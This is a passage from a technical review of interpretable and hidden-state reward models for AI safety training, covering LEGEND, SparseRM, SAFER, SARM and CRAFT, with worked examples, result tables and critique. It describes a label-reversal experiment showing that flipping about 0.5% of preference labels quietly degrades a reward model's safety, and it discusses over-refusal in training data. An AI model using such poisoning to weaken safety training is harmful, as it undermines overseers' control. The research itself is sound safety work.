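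Meta's researchers converted each rating into a margin and used it in the reward-model loss in the same way as Deng and colleagues' fixed margin of 1. In one version, the four rating levels had margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A varying margin pushes the model to score clearly different answers further apart than similar ones.

Because human ratings are expensive, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and used the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses as the margin. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, meaning the ensemble disagreed with the label. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages. LEGEND avoids this method's drawback of having to train several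 reward models to improve another.

### From an average difference to a margin

LEGEND's annotator is a copy of Llama-2-7B that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, so it follows instructions but has had no safety training. It writes harmful answers to the questions in AdvBench. A template such as "I cannot answer that" supplies a harmless answer to each question. The annotator then reads every question with each of its two answers, and the researchers record the last token's hidden state. Averaging the differences over *N* questions and scaling the result to length 1 gives the safety direction **d**:

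$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{safe}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{harm}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Whatever differs from one question to the next tends to cancel in the average, while anything that consistently separates the two kinds of answer remains. To annotate a pair from a preference dataset, the same model reads the chosen and rejected answers, and LEGEND projects the difference between their states onto **d**:

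$$\mu = \big(\mathbf{h}_w - \mathbf{h}_l\big)\cdot \mathbf{d}$$

It then sorts all the projections into ten bins of equal size. Pairs in the lowest bin get a margin of 0.1, those in the next 0.2, and so on up to 1.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and the differences for two AdvBench questions were (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives **d** = (0.6, 0.8). If a preference pair's chosen answer has the state (3, 2) and its rejected answer has (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1) and its projection onto **d** is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If that falls in the eighth bin, the margin is 0.8. A second pair with a difference of (4, −3) would have a projection of zero, even though its answers are more than twice as far apart, because that difference is perpendicular to the safety direction.

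If the reward model scores the first pair's chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.31. The margin of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.60 and the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.27 to 0.45. For two pairs with the same score gap, a margin of 1 gives at most about 2.5 times the weight of a margin of 0.1, so LEGEND changes the relative weight of pairs fairly mildly.

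Binning also discards the size of the projections. Each margin is assigned to a tenth of the pairs, whether most pairs in the dataset are nearly tied or differ sharply. A pair with a negative projection, where the rejected answer looks safer, still gets one of the low margins and keeps its label.

In one example that Feng and colleagues published from their annotated data, a user asks for a US senator's home address, the chosen answer offers to help, and the rejected answer refuses. The label is almost certainly wrong, and LEGEND gave the pair a margin of 0.0. (The released margins seem to start at 0 instead of 0.1, which makes little difference to training.) The low margin weakens the label's effect, but the reward model still learns to prefer the offer to help. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they reversed the labels their ensemble rated least reliable, and LEGEND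 could likewise reverse the labels of pairs with strongly negative projections.

### Accuracy and annotation time

Feng and colleagues trained reward models on two small datasets. Harmless has 12,254 training pairs and 662 test pairs from the single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF, and Safe-RLHF has 9,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The main results cover three Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Llama-2-7B-chat. The extended version of the paper adds results for three Qwen models. The table gives the average gain in ranking accuracy, in percentage points, over the same reward models trained without margins.

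| Source of the margins | Harmless, 4 models | Safe-RLHF, 4 models | Harmless, 7 models | Safe-RLHF, 7 models | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.81 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 24–92 minutes |
| Three reward models | 1.89 | 2.62 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 72–276 minutes |
| LEGEND | 2.05 | 2.34 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 21–23 minutes |

LEGEND improved all seven reward models on both datasets. If margins made no difference and the seven results were independent, the chance of all seven improving on a given dataset would be 1 in 128, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, since a gain of 2.05 points on Harmless means about 14 more pairs ranked correctly.

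LEGEND leads the ensemble on Harmless when the results are averaged over four models, but trails it on both datasets when all seven are included. *Legend* (2024), the first version of the paper, had all seven in its main table and described LEGEND as slightly behind the ensemble of three. It is fair to call the two methods about equal, because these averages vary even between similar versions of the ensemble. Margins from one reward model and from three rank the training pairs almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95, yet their gains differ by about a point in the four-model averages.

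LEGEND's clearer advantage is speed. It annotated the data up to 12 times as fast as the ensemble of three. That excludes the initial fine-tuning of the annotator, but other developers can download the fine-tuned annotator. The developer must still train the final reward model. If that training takes as long as an ensemble of one, the whole process for Llama-2-7B-chat on Safe-RLHF takes about 105 minutes with LEGEND and 336 with the ensemble of three, so LEGEND is about three times as fast. For the smallest Pythia model, it is about twice as fast.

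### Testing the projection, the bins and the annotator

Feng and colleagues removed the projection and the bins one at a time, varied the number of bins, and repeated everything with a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 as the annotator. Without the projection, the margin reflects the distance between the two hidden states in any direction. The figures are again average gains over training without margins, for the four main reward models.

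| Version | 7B annotator, Harmless | 7B annotator, Safe-RLHF | 13B annotator, Harmless | 13B annotator, Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.67 | −1.04 | −0.12 | −0.39 |
| No bins | 1.39 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 bins | 0.07 | 1.69 | 1.49 | −0.61 |
| 5 bins | 1.30 | 1.99 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| 7 bins | 1.21 | −0.01 | 1.52 | 0.01 |
| 10 bins (standard) | 2.05 | 2.34 | 1.36 | −0.11 |

The standard version, which uses the projection, beat the version without it in all four columns, by up to 3.4 points. Feng and colleagues explain that the raw distance between two answers reflects every way they differ, not only safety. The results support this explanation and make it unlikely that an arbitrary set of margins would work equally well.

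The case for binning is weaker. The researchers argue that small differences between projections are mostly noise, which binning removes, and that binning adds at least 1.42 points on Safe-RLHF. With the smaller annotator, that holds for three, five and ten bins, but the gain disappeared with seven, which noise removal doesn't explain. With the larger annotator, every binned version did worse on Safe-RLHF than the version without bins. Ten bins gave the best result with the smaller annotator on both datasets, so the headline gains may be partly due to a lucky choice of bin count. Averaged over all four bin counts, the gains are 1.2 points on Harmless and 1.5 on Safe-RLHF.

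Feng and colleagues also suggest that larger reward models benefit from more bins because they can learn finer distinctions. Llama-2-7B-chat did best on Safe-RLHF with ten bins, but its second-best setting was three bins, ahead of both five and seven.

### Why a larger annotator did worse

On Safe-RLHF, the standard version gained 2.34 points with the 7-billion-parameter annotator and lost 0.11 with the 13-billion-parameter one. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's projections, which cluster more tightly around the middle. They take the clustering as a sign that the model separates harmful from harmless answers less clearly. They suggest choosing the annotator whose projections have the lowest kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails.

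This explanation has two problems. First, equal-sized bins depend only on the order of the projections, so a tighter cluster could do harm only if noise then changed that order, but the two annotators ranked the Safe-RLHF pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.79. Second, on Harmless the annotators agreed less (0.66) and differed more in kurtosis (2.91 for the larger and 0.33 for the smaller), yet the larger annotator still brought a gain of 1.36 points.

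Chance variation between training runs could explain much of the difference. Deng and colleagues' hybrid reward also worked poorly with Llama-2-13B, but two mixed results are not enough to conclude that safety is harder to read from larger models. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would be a better test than comparing kurtosis.

### Agreement with people

Three people rated, on a three-level scale, how much better the chosen answer was in 100 pairs from each dataset, and their ratings were combined by vote. LEGEND's margins, sorted into three levels, matched the combined rating on 47% of Harmless pairs and 46% of Safe-RLHF pairs. The ensemble of three matched on 29% and 30%. LEGEND is closer to human judgment, as Feng and colleagues conclude, but much of its agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, computed from their counts, is 0.19 and 0.14 for LEGEND and slightly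 below zero for the ensemble.

LEGEND's equal bins limit how closely it can match the human ratings. It aims to put a third of each full dataset in the lowest level, "Negligibly Better/Unsure", but the human vote put 50 of the Harmless pairs and 59 of the Safe-RLHF pairs there. GPT-4 differed from the human vote much more. It rated 91 of the 100 Harmless pairs "Distinctly Superior", compared with 24 for the human vote, so asking a language model for margins directly is not an easy substitute. Even perfect agreement with the human raters wouldn't show that a margin measures harm alone, because their instructions also told them to consider relevance, clarity, completeness and tone.

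These results complicate the usual explanation of why margins help. On Safe-RLHF, LEGEND's margins were almost uncorrelated with the ensemble's (−0.08), and the ensemble's margins matched human judgments no better than chance. Both sets of margins still improved the reward models by a similar amount, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the margins capture degrees of harm.

### Harmless but irrelevant answers

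Feng and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A 6-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 32, 64, 128 or 256 answers to each of 100 questions from Safe-RLHF, and GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models selected. With 128 or 256 candidates, the Pythia-2.8B and Qwen-4B reward models trained with LEGEND had win rates 7 to 14 points higher than the same models trained without margins. LEGEND's reported advantage over the ensemble of three was 3 points.

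With 100 questions, a 3-point lead is only three more wins than losses, which means very little. The larger leads are more encouraging but not conclusive, because many comparisons ended in ties. If a 14-point lead consisted of 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven among the 70 decided questions about one time in eight.

With 32 or 64 candidates, the LEGEND reward model sometimes lost. Feng and colleagues read these cases and found that it had picked harmless answers unrelated to the question. GPT-4, the judge, preferred the other model's answers, which were more relevant but potentially harmful. They attribute the losses to the reward model prioritizing harmlessness and the judge rewarding relevance, and add that a larger pool gives the reward model more harmless answers to choose from. But GPT-4 was told to pick the less harmful answer, so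 if they are right, it partly ignored its instructions.

The way LEGEND builds its direction may also contribute. In every AdvBench pair, the harmful answer engages with the question, while the harmless one is a stock phrase that would fit any question. The average difference could therefore include a component for ignoring the question, which would give larger margins to pairs where the chosen answer ignores it. Projecting unrelated answers onto the direction would test this. If they score as high as refusals, harmless answers that discuss the question, such as a warning with an explanation, would make better examples than stock phrases.

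A larger pool may not help, because it contains more irrelevant answers as well as more good ones. The unsafe rate would not show whether the selected answers are irrelevant. A developer who selects answers with such a reward model needs a separate score for relevance or helpfulness.

### Margins in reinforcement learning and on larger datasets

Feng and colleagues avoided PPO because it runs slowly and has difficulty converging, so they didn't test their reward models in reinforcement learning. Margins might cause problems in that setting. In *Llama 2*, margins pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. *Llama 2* warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. Best-of-N wouldn't reveal this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

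The benefit may also shrink as datasets grow. Meta had collected more than a million comparisons, and human-rated margins raised the average accuracy of its helpfulness reward model only from 62.5% to 63.0%. For its next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta removed the margin because the improvements diminished as the data grew. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard.

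Later research on margins has mostly examined where to get information about preference strength. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, which is easier to judge than a numerical strength for each. *IRPM* (2026) reports that scaling margins to preference strength gave a 1.1% gain in a reward model that generates its judgments as text. LEGEND doesn't need labels of preference strength, so it is most attractive to a developer with around ten thousand preference pairs and no budget for more annotation.

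## SparseRM and SAFER: reward models built from and examined with sparse features

LEGEND reduces safety to a single direction, so it can't distinguish an insult from instructions for fraud or from the wording of a refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state into many directions, which researchers can often describe in words. Liu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) used such directions to build SparseRM, a small reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used them to examine trained reward models and their preference data.

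### Splitting a hidden state into features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state **h** into a much longer list of activations **f**, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the few that remain:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_j f_j\, \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each **d**_j is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, and researchers call each entry a feature. A feature fires when its activation *f_j* is above zero. Training needs no labels and minimises

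$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the right-hand term penalises large activations. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

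To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common.

### SparseRM's 256 directions

SparseRM starts from a published SAE and 1,000 labelled preference pairs. Liu and colleagues run both answers of each pair through the language model and count how often each feature fires on the last token. A feature that fires on 60% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.4. They keep the 128 features most skewed toward chosen answers and the 128 most skewed toward rejected ones. Using fewer features lowered accuracy, and using more helped little or not at all.

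The method then takes the dot product of the hidden state with each of the 256 directions, whether or not the feature fired, and uses these values instead of the sparse activations. In the example above, the activations are 0, 0 and 5, but the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF was 94.4% with the dot products and 92.4% with the activations. Liu and colleagues explain that a handful of nonzero activations can't convey everything relevant to a preference. But using dot products makes SparseRM a dense readout of a smaller space, and the SAE only determines which 256 directions make up that space.

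A small network with one hidden layer turns the 256 numbers into a score *s*. It has about 130,000 parameters and learns from a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

If γ = 1 and the chosen answer scores 0.4 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry loss did almost as well as this loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 94.0%. Binary cross-entropy, which treats every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad, reached only 85.7%. Liu and colleagues explain that binary cross-entropy ignores the relative order of the two answers.

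Liu and colleagues illustrate the features with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Four of the top ten features had descriptions related to judging statements, such as "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". These examples don't establish that the features chosen for safety are equally easy to interpret.

### Five rounds of filtered DPO

Liu and colleagues tested SparseRM as a filter in online iterative training. In each round, they showed the policy a few examples and asked it to write a "correct" and an "incorrect" answer to each prompt. SparseRM used the base model's hidden states to score both answers, and discarded the pair if the "incorrect" one scored higher. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO. They ran five rounds and reported the checkpoint with the best evaluation accuracy.

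Because the base model stays fixed, SparseRM avoids the representation drift that Deng and colleagues tried to correct by retraining their reward. However, it can only reject a pair, not pick the best of several answers or reverse a label, so even a much better reward model might change the policy just slightly.

The example answers may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' red-teaming examples, the "correct" answer to a question about scaring somebody with a gun is a long refusal, and the "incorrect" one is "You can't do that." A shoplifting example follows the same pattern. A policy that imitates these examples will produce pairs of refusals that differ in length and politeness. Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can make a model refuse less often. SparseRM wouldn't necessarily remove these pairs, since it checks only which answer scores higher.

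### Comparison with reward models trained on the same examples

The baselines also learned from 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. They include a standard reward model and GeneralizableRM, which constrains the model's hidden states to help it generalise. JudgeLM and GRAM are generative reward models, which are language models that express their judgments as text. All four used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but each still had between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters, at least 300 times as many as SparseRM.

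The table gives each trained policy's log-probability accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher log-probability.

| Filter | Gemma-2-2B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Gemma-2-2B, red-teaming | Gemma-2-9B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Gemma-2-9B, red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 73.4% | 61.8% | 78.1% | 58.9% |
| Standard reward model | 77.9% | 65.2% | 78.7% | 59.3% |
| JudgeLM | 75.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 60.1% |
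| GRAM | 79.0% | 65.8% | 79.3% | 60.7% |
| GeneralizableRM | 79.4% | 67.8% | 78.9% | 61.2% |
| SparseRM | 79.5% | 67.0% | 79.9% | 60.4% |

With both policies, SparseRM beat the standard reward model by 1.1 to 1.8 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and red-teaming. For each policy, it scored highest on PKU-SafeRLHF, but GeneralizableRM beat it on red-teaming. GRAM also beat it on red-teaming with the larger policy. With the smaller policy, Llama-3.1-8B, SparseRM led GRAM by 0.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.7 on red-teaming.

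Most of these differences are small. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM's lead of 1.2 points over the standard reward model amounts to 12 of the 1,000 test pairs, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. SparseRM's advantage over the standard reward model is plausibly real because the results consistently favor it, but the ranking of the best three methods is uncertain. Filtering clearly helped the smaller policy, whose score on PKU-SafeRLHF rose by 6.1 points with SparseRM.

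The small training set also favours a small readout, because a thousand examples is little data for training tens of millions of parameters. Standard reward models are usually trained on far more. Deng and colleagues trained a reward model on much more of PKU-SafeRLHF, and it beat their hidden-state reward. SparseRM is therefore most attractive to developers with very few labels.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measures log-probability accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues' results showed to be a poor guide to behaviour. It therefore does not show whether the trained policies give fewer harmful answers, refuse harmless requests or remain useful. Length may also distort the red-teaming scores, which are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If the rejected answers in the test set are as short as those in the examples, their length alone gives them an advantage. Measuring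 the policies' unsafe rates would be a more direct test.

### Random directions and a dense probe

Liu and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to run two controls that help explain SparseRM's accuracy. The first replaced the chosen directions with random ones. The second was a model called DenseRM, whose head received the complete hidden state.

| Input to the head | Reward accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward accuracy, red-teaming | Policy accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Policy accuracy, red-teaming |
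|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | not reported | not reported |
| SparseRM's directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 79.9% | 60.4% |
| Complete hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 78.7% | 59.5% |

Random directions do well because each one overlaps slightly with whatever direction separates safer answers from less safe ones. In Gemma-2-9B's hidden state, which has 3,584 dimensions, the best combination of 256 random directions has an average cosine of about √(256/3,584), or 0.27, with any given direction. This is enough to tell the two kinds of answer apart if they are well separated. Choosing directions with the SAE instead of at random removed about a fifth of the remaining errors on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is useful, but most of SparseRM's accuracy doesn't depend on finding meaningful features.

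Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem in standard tests of SAEs. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or close to, random values and compared them with fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with individual features. In artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. One of the three was JumpReLU, the design behind the Gemma dictionaries that SparseRM uses. A rare kind of harm might therefore have no feature of its own.

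The comparison with DenseRM, the dense control, is the main evidence that SparseRM is better for training a policy. DenseRM ranked labelled pairs slightly better, but the policy trained with it scored 1.2 points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.9 lower on red-teaming. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. They found that the cosine similarity between the policy's answers and the training answers was lower in the full hidden state than in SparseRM's 256 numbers.

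That measurement doesn't establish that the selected features produce the benefit. A projection can make two sets of answers look alike by discarding information, including information about safety. DenseRM could also overfit more easily, because with a head of the same design it would have about 1.8 million parameters, 14 times as many as SparseRM. Running the five rounds of training with 256 random directions would show whether the benefit comes from the selected features or just from a smaller input.

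### Sparse and dense readouts on unfamiliar data

Most other comparisons don't support the idea that sparse features generalise better. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts from a different distribution. Probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which was part of the reason the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. The task is close to SparseRM's, but it classifies prompts instead of answers.

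*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether sparse features could be used to predict if a question was answerable. On familiar data, the best single features were about 0.8 accurate, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. On unfamiliar data, the results varied widely, and a few features matched the linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods fail when familiar features appear in new combinations.

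The strongest evidence for sparse features comes from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studied changes that preserve a text's meaning but reverse a reward model's preference. The paper used GPT-4o to reword pairs from HH-RLHF until the reward model preferred the wrong answer, then tested whether a classifier could distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier's accuracy was 94.6% with SAE features and 50.9%, no better than guessing, with raw hidden states.

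Part of that gap may come from the classifier's use of averages over all the tokens in an answer. If one number in the hidden state is +2 for one token and −2 for another, the raw average is zero. An SAE processes each token before averaging, so if it has separate features for the two directions, both still contribute to the average. The SAEs had also been trained on HH-RLHF, and their lead was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 85.3% against 68.1%. Sparse features may be good for detecting unusual inputs without being better at ranking answers by safety.

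### How SAFER finds safety features

SAFER applies an SAE to the reward model itself. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as reward models, using about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's hidden states, first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data. The SAE keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

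To find features related to safety, they add up each feature's activations over all chosen answers (*a*⁺) and all rejected ones (*a*⁻) and compute

$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

where *C* is the average of *a*⁺ + *a*⁻ across features. If *C* = 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, but one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. The constant therefore keeps rare features from ranking highly on the basis of a few examples.

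GPT-4o then rates the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and SAFER keeps 32 features rated 5. It treats a feature as safe if *s_i* is positive and unsafe if *s_i* is negative. Each answer's score is the total activation of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features, divided by the answer's length in tokens. A pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

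A low score can reveal a wrong label, but correctly labelled pairs can also score low. In one mislabelled pair, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen answer explains how to hide one's tracks, while the rejected one advises against it, and the pair scores −2.28. In a correctly labelled pair that scores −1.39, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen answer gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to discuss poisoning. Training on this pair discourages a reward model from favouring needless refusals, so a developer who deletes low-scoring pairs without reading them could make over-refusal worse.

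The labels also determine whether a feature counts as safe. SAFER classes one feature as unsafe even though GPT-4o describes it as emphasising respect, consent and the avoidance of harm. In one of the feature's example pairs, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature probably activates on cautious language, which annotators rejected when the request was harmless.

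### Corrupting and cleaning the training data

Shi and colleagues tested the scores by changing the preference data and training new reward models. To corrupt the data, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and for comparison they reversed the labels of random pairs and of pairs selected by the gap between the reward model's own scores for the two responses. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

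| Labels reversed | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.5%, chosen by SAFER | 83.1% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5%, chosen by SAFER | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing about 500 labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points and barely affected its chat accuracy. An ordinary check of general quality would miss such an attack. The result is also good evidence that SAFER's scores identify the pairs a reward model learns about safety from. When GPT-4o-mini chose the pairs by reading them, reversing 5% of the labels left the smaller model's safety accuracy at 91.9%.

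Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. The smaller model's gain is about 14 of 740 test pairs. SAFER beat random deletion at all five deletion rates for both models, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Random deletion moved the smaller model's score by up to 1.1 points, and for deleting 8% of the pairs, Shi and colleagues report 93.4% in one table and 92.9% in another.

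These tests don't show that the SAE is necessary. LEGEND, which can rank preference pairs using a single direction and no SAE, would be a natural comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at detecting poor-quality datasets. Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect of cleaner data on a policy's answers is unknown.

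They did check whether one safety feature, which fires on refusals and on text that discourages violence, affects the reward directly. Multiplying its activation by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The feature therefore influences the reward mainly in safety-related text, though the result would be the same if the reward model were responding to the wording of refusals.

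### SARM and editing a reward model's features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) introduces SARM, which builds the features into the reward model. SARM keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model, adds a frozen SAE encoder, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the feature activations. Training adjusts these weights and the layers below the encoder, so SARM is interpretable but takes more compute to train than SparseRM. Its largest version has 4.3 billion parameters.

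That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong conventional reward model, scored 71.8. On the safety part, however, SARM scored lower than Skywork, 91.3 to 94.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered SARM's overall score to 68.4 and its safety score to 88.9. The trained features matter more here than in SparseRM, but a random encoder again preserves most of the performance.

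SARM's weighted sum shows exactly how much each feature adds to a reward. Estimates of each component's contribution are less reliable in a conventional reward model, where later layers can compensate for a change in earlier ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested two conventional reward models by comparing each component's apparent contribution with the change in reward after an intervention on that component. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, although each came from only three preference pairs.

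Developers can also edit SARM by changing a feature's weight. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of one safety feature, rewards rose for safe answers to safety-related prompts and stayed nearly the same for everything else. *SteerRM* (2026) edits existing reward models without retraining them. It compares answers that differ only in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features when the reward model scores an answer.

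## Hidden-state rewards inside reinforcement learning

SparseRM only filtered pairs for DPO, and the hybrid reward of Deng and colleagues only set how far each pair could move the policy. Reinforcement learning depends much more on the reward score, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Two systems from 2026 take that score from hidden states. CRAFT trains reasoning models to be safe, and RLFR trains a model to make fewer factual errors.

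### Safe, unsafe and "rethink" regions

Rewarding only the final answer can leave a model's reasoning unsafe. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that PPO and GRPO made final answers safe but consistently failed to make the reasoning safe. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SARA, has a language model judge the reasoning text. CRAFT, from *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead reads the hidden state of the last reasoning token.

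CRAFT first learns where different kinds of reasoning lie in hidden-state space. Its examples come from R2D-R1, a dataset whose reasoning traces are labelled safe, unsafe or "rethink", which means the reasoning isn't clearly harmful but needs another look. A model labels its own reasoning, and Llama Guard checks the labels.

A small network turns the hidden state into a shorter vector **z** of length 1. Each label has a prototype **μ**, a running average that marks the centre of its region. The main loss is

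$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = \max\big(0,\; \eta - \mathbf{z}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}} + \mathbf{z}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}}\big) + \gamma_{\text{rt}}\big(1 - \mathbf{z}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{rethink}}\big)$$

The left-hand term reaches zero once **z** is closer to the safe prototype than to the unsafe one by a margin η. If η = 0.5 and the dot products of **z** with the safe and unsafe prototypes are 0.6 and 0.3, the term is 0.2. The right-hand term pulls **z** towards the rethink prototype. As printed, the formula is the same for every trace, so it would pull unsafe traces towards the safe region too. Luo and colleagues say that unsafe traces move towards the unsafe prototype, so the terms presumably change with the trace's label.

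Two more losses refine the map. One keeps reworded copies of a trace close together and away from other traces, so that **z** depends less on wording. The other trains a safety head to convert **z** into a probability *p_z* that the reasoning is safe, with targets of 0 for unsafe, 0.5 for rethink and 1 for safe. The head also learns to match a frozen text classifier, so the hidden-state score inherits some of that classifier's mistakes.

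Luo and colleagues describe rethink traces as lying between safe and unsafe ones, but this is true only along the line joining the average safe and unsafe states. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, those two states are 41.8 units apart. The average rethink state is 63.7 units from the safe one and 54.1 from the unsafe one. Its projection onto the line falls 83% of the way from safe to unsafe, but the distances imply that the state itself is about 54 units off the line. Rethink traces therefore differ from the others in much more than their degree of safety.

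### Three rewards and GRPO

CRAFT then trains the policy with three rewards. The latent reward measures the direction of **z**, the textual reward measures the safety of the final answer, and the consistency reward compares the two:

$$R_{\text{latent}} = \alpha\cos(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\cos(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{rethink}})$$

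$$R_{\text{text}} = 2P - 1, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - P|$$

Here *P* is the probability that the final answer is safe, based on the scorer from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The total reward *R* is a weighted sum of the three.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the total rewards of the *G* outputs that the policy writes for a prompt and converts each into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

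Training raises the probability of tokens in outputs with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in outputs with negative advantages. The group average replaces the critic used in PPO, so GRPO needs one fewer model.

Suppose the policy writes three outputs to a harmful prompt and the rewards have equal weights.

| Output | Latent | Textual | Consistency | Advantage, textual reward only | Advantage, all three |
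|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning, then a refusal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.71 | +1.33 |
| Harmful reasoning, then a refusal | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Harmful reasoning and answer | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.00 | −1.41 | −1.09 |

The textual reward alone encourages a refusal equally whether or not it follows harmful reasoning. With all three rewards, training discourages refusals that follow harmful reasoning. The consistency reward is highest for the worst output, because its reasoning and answer are equally harmful, so this reward is useful only with the other two.

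### Safety and reasoning scores

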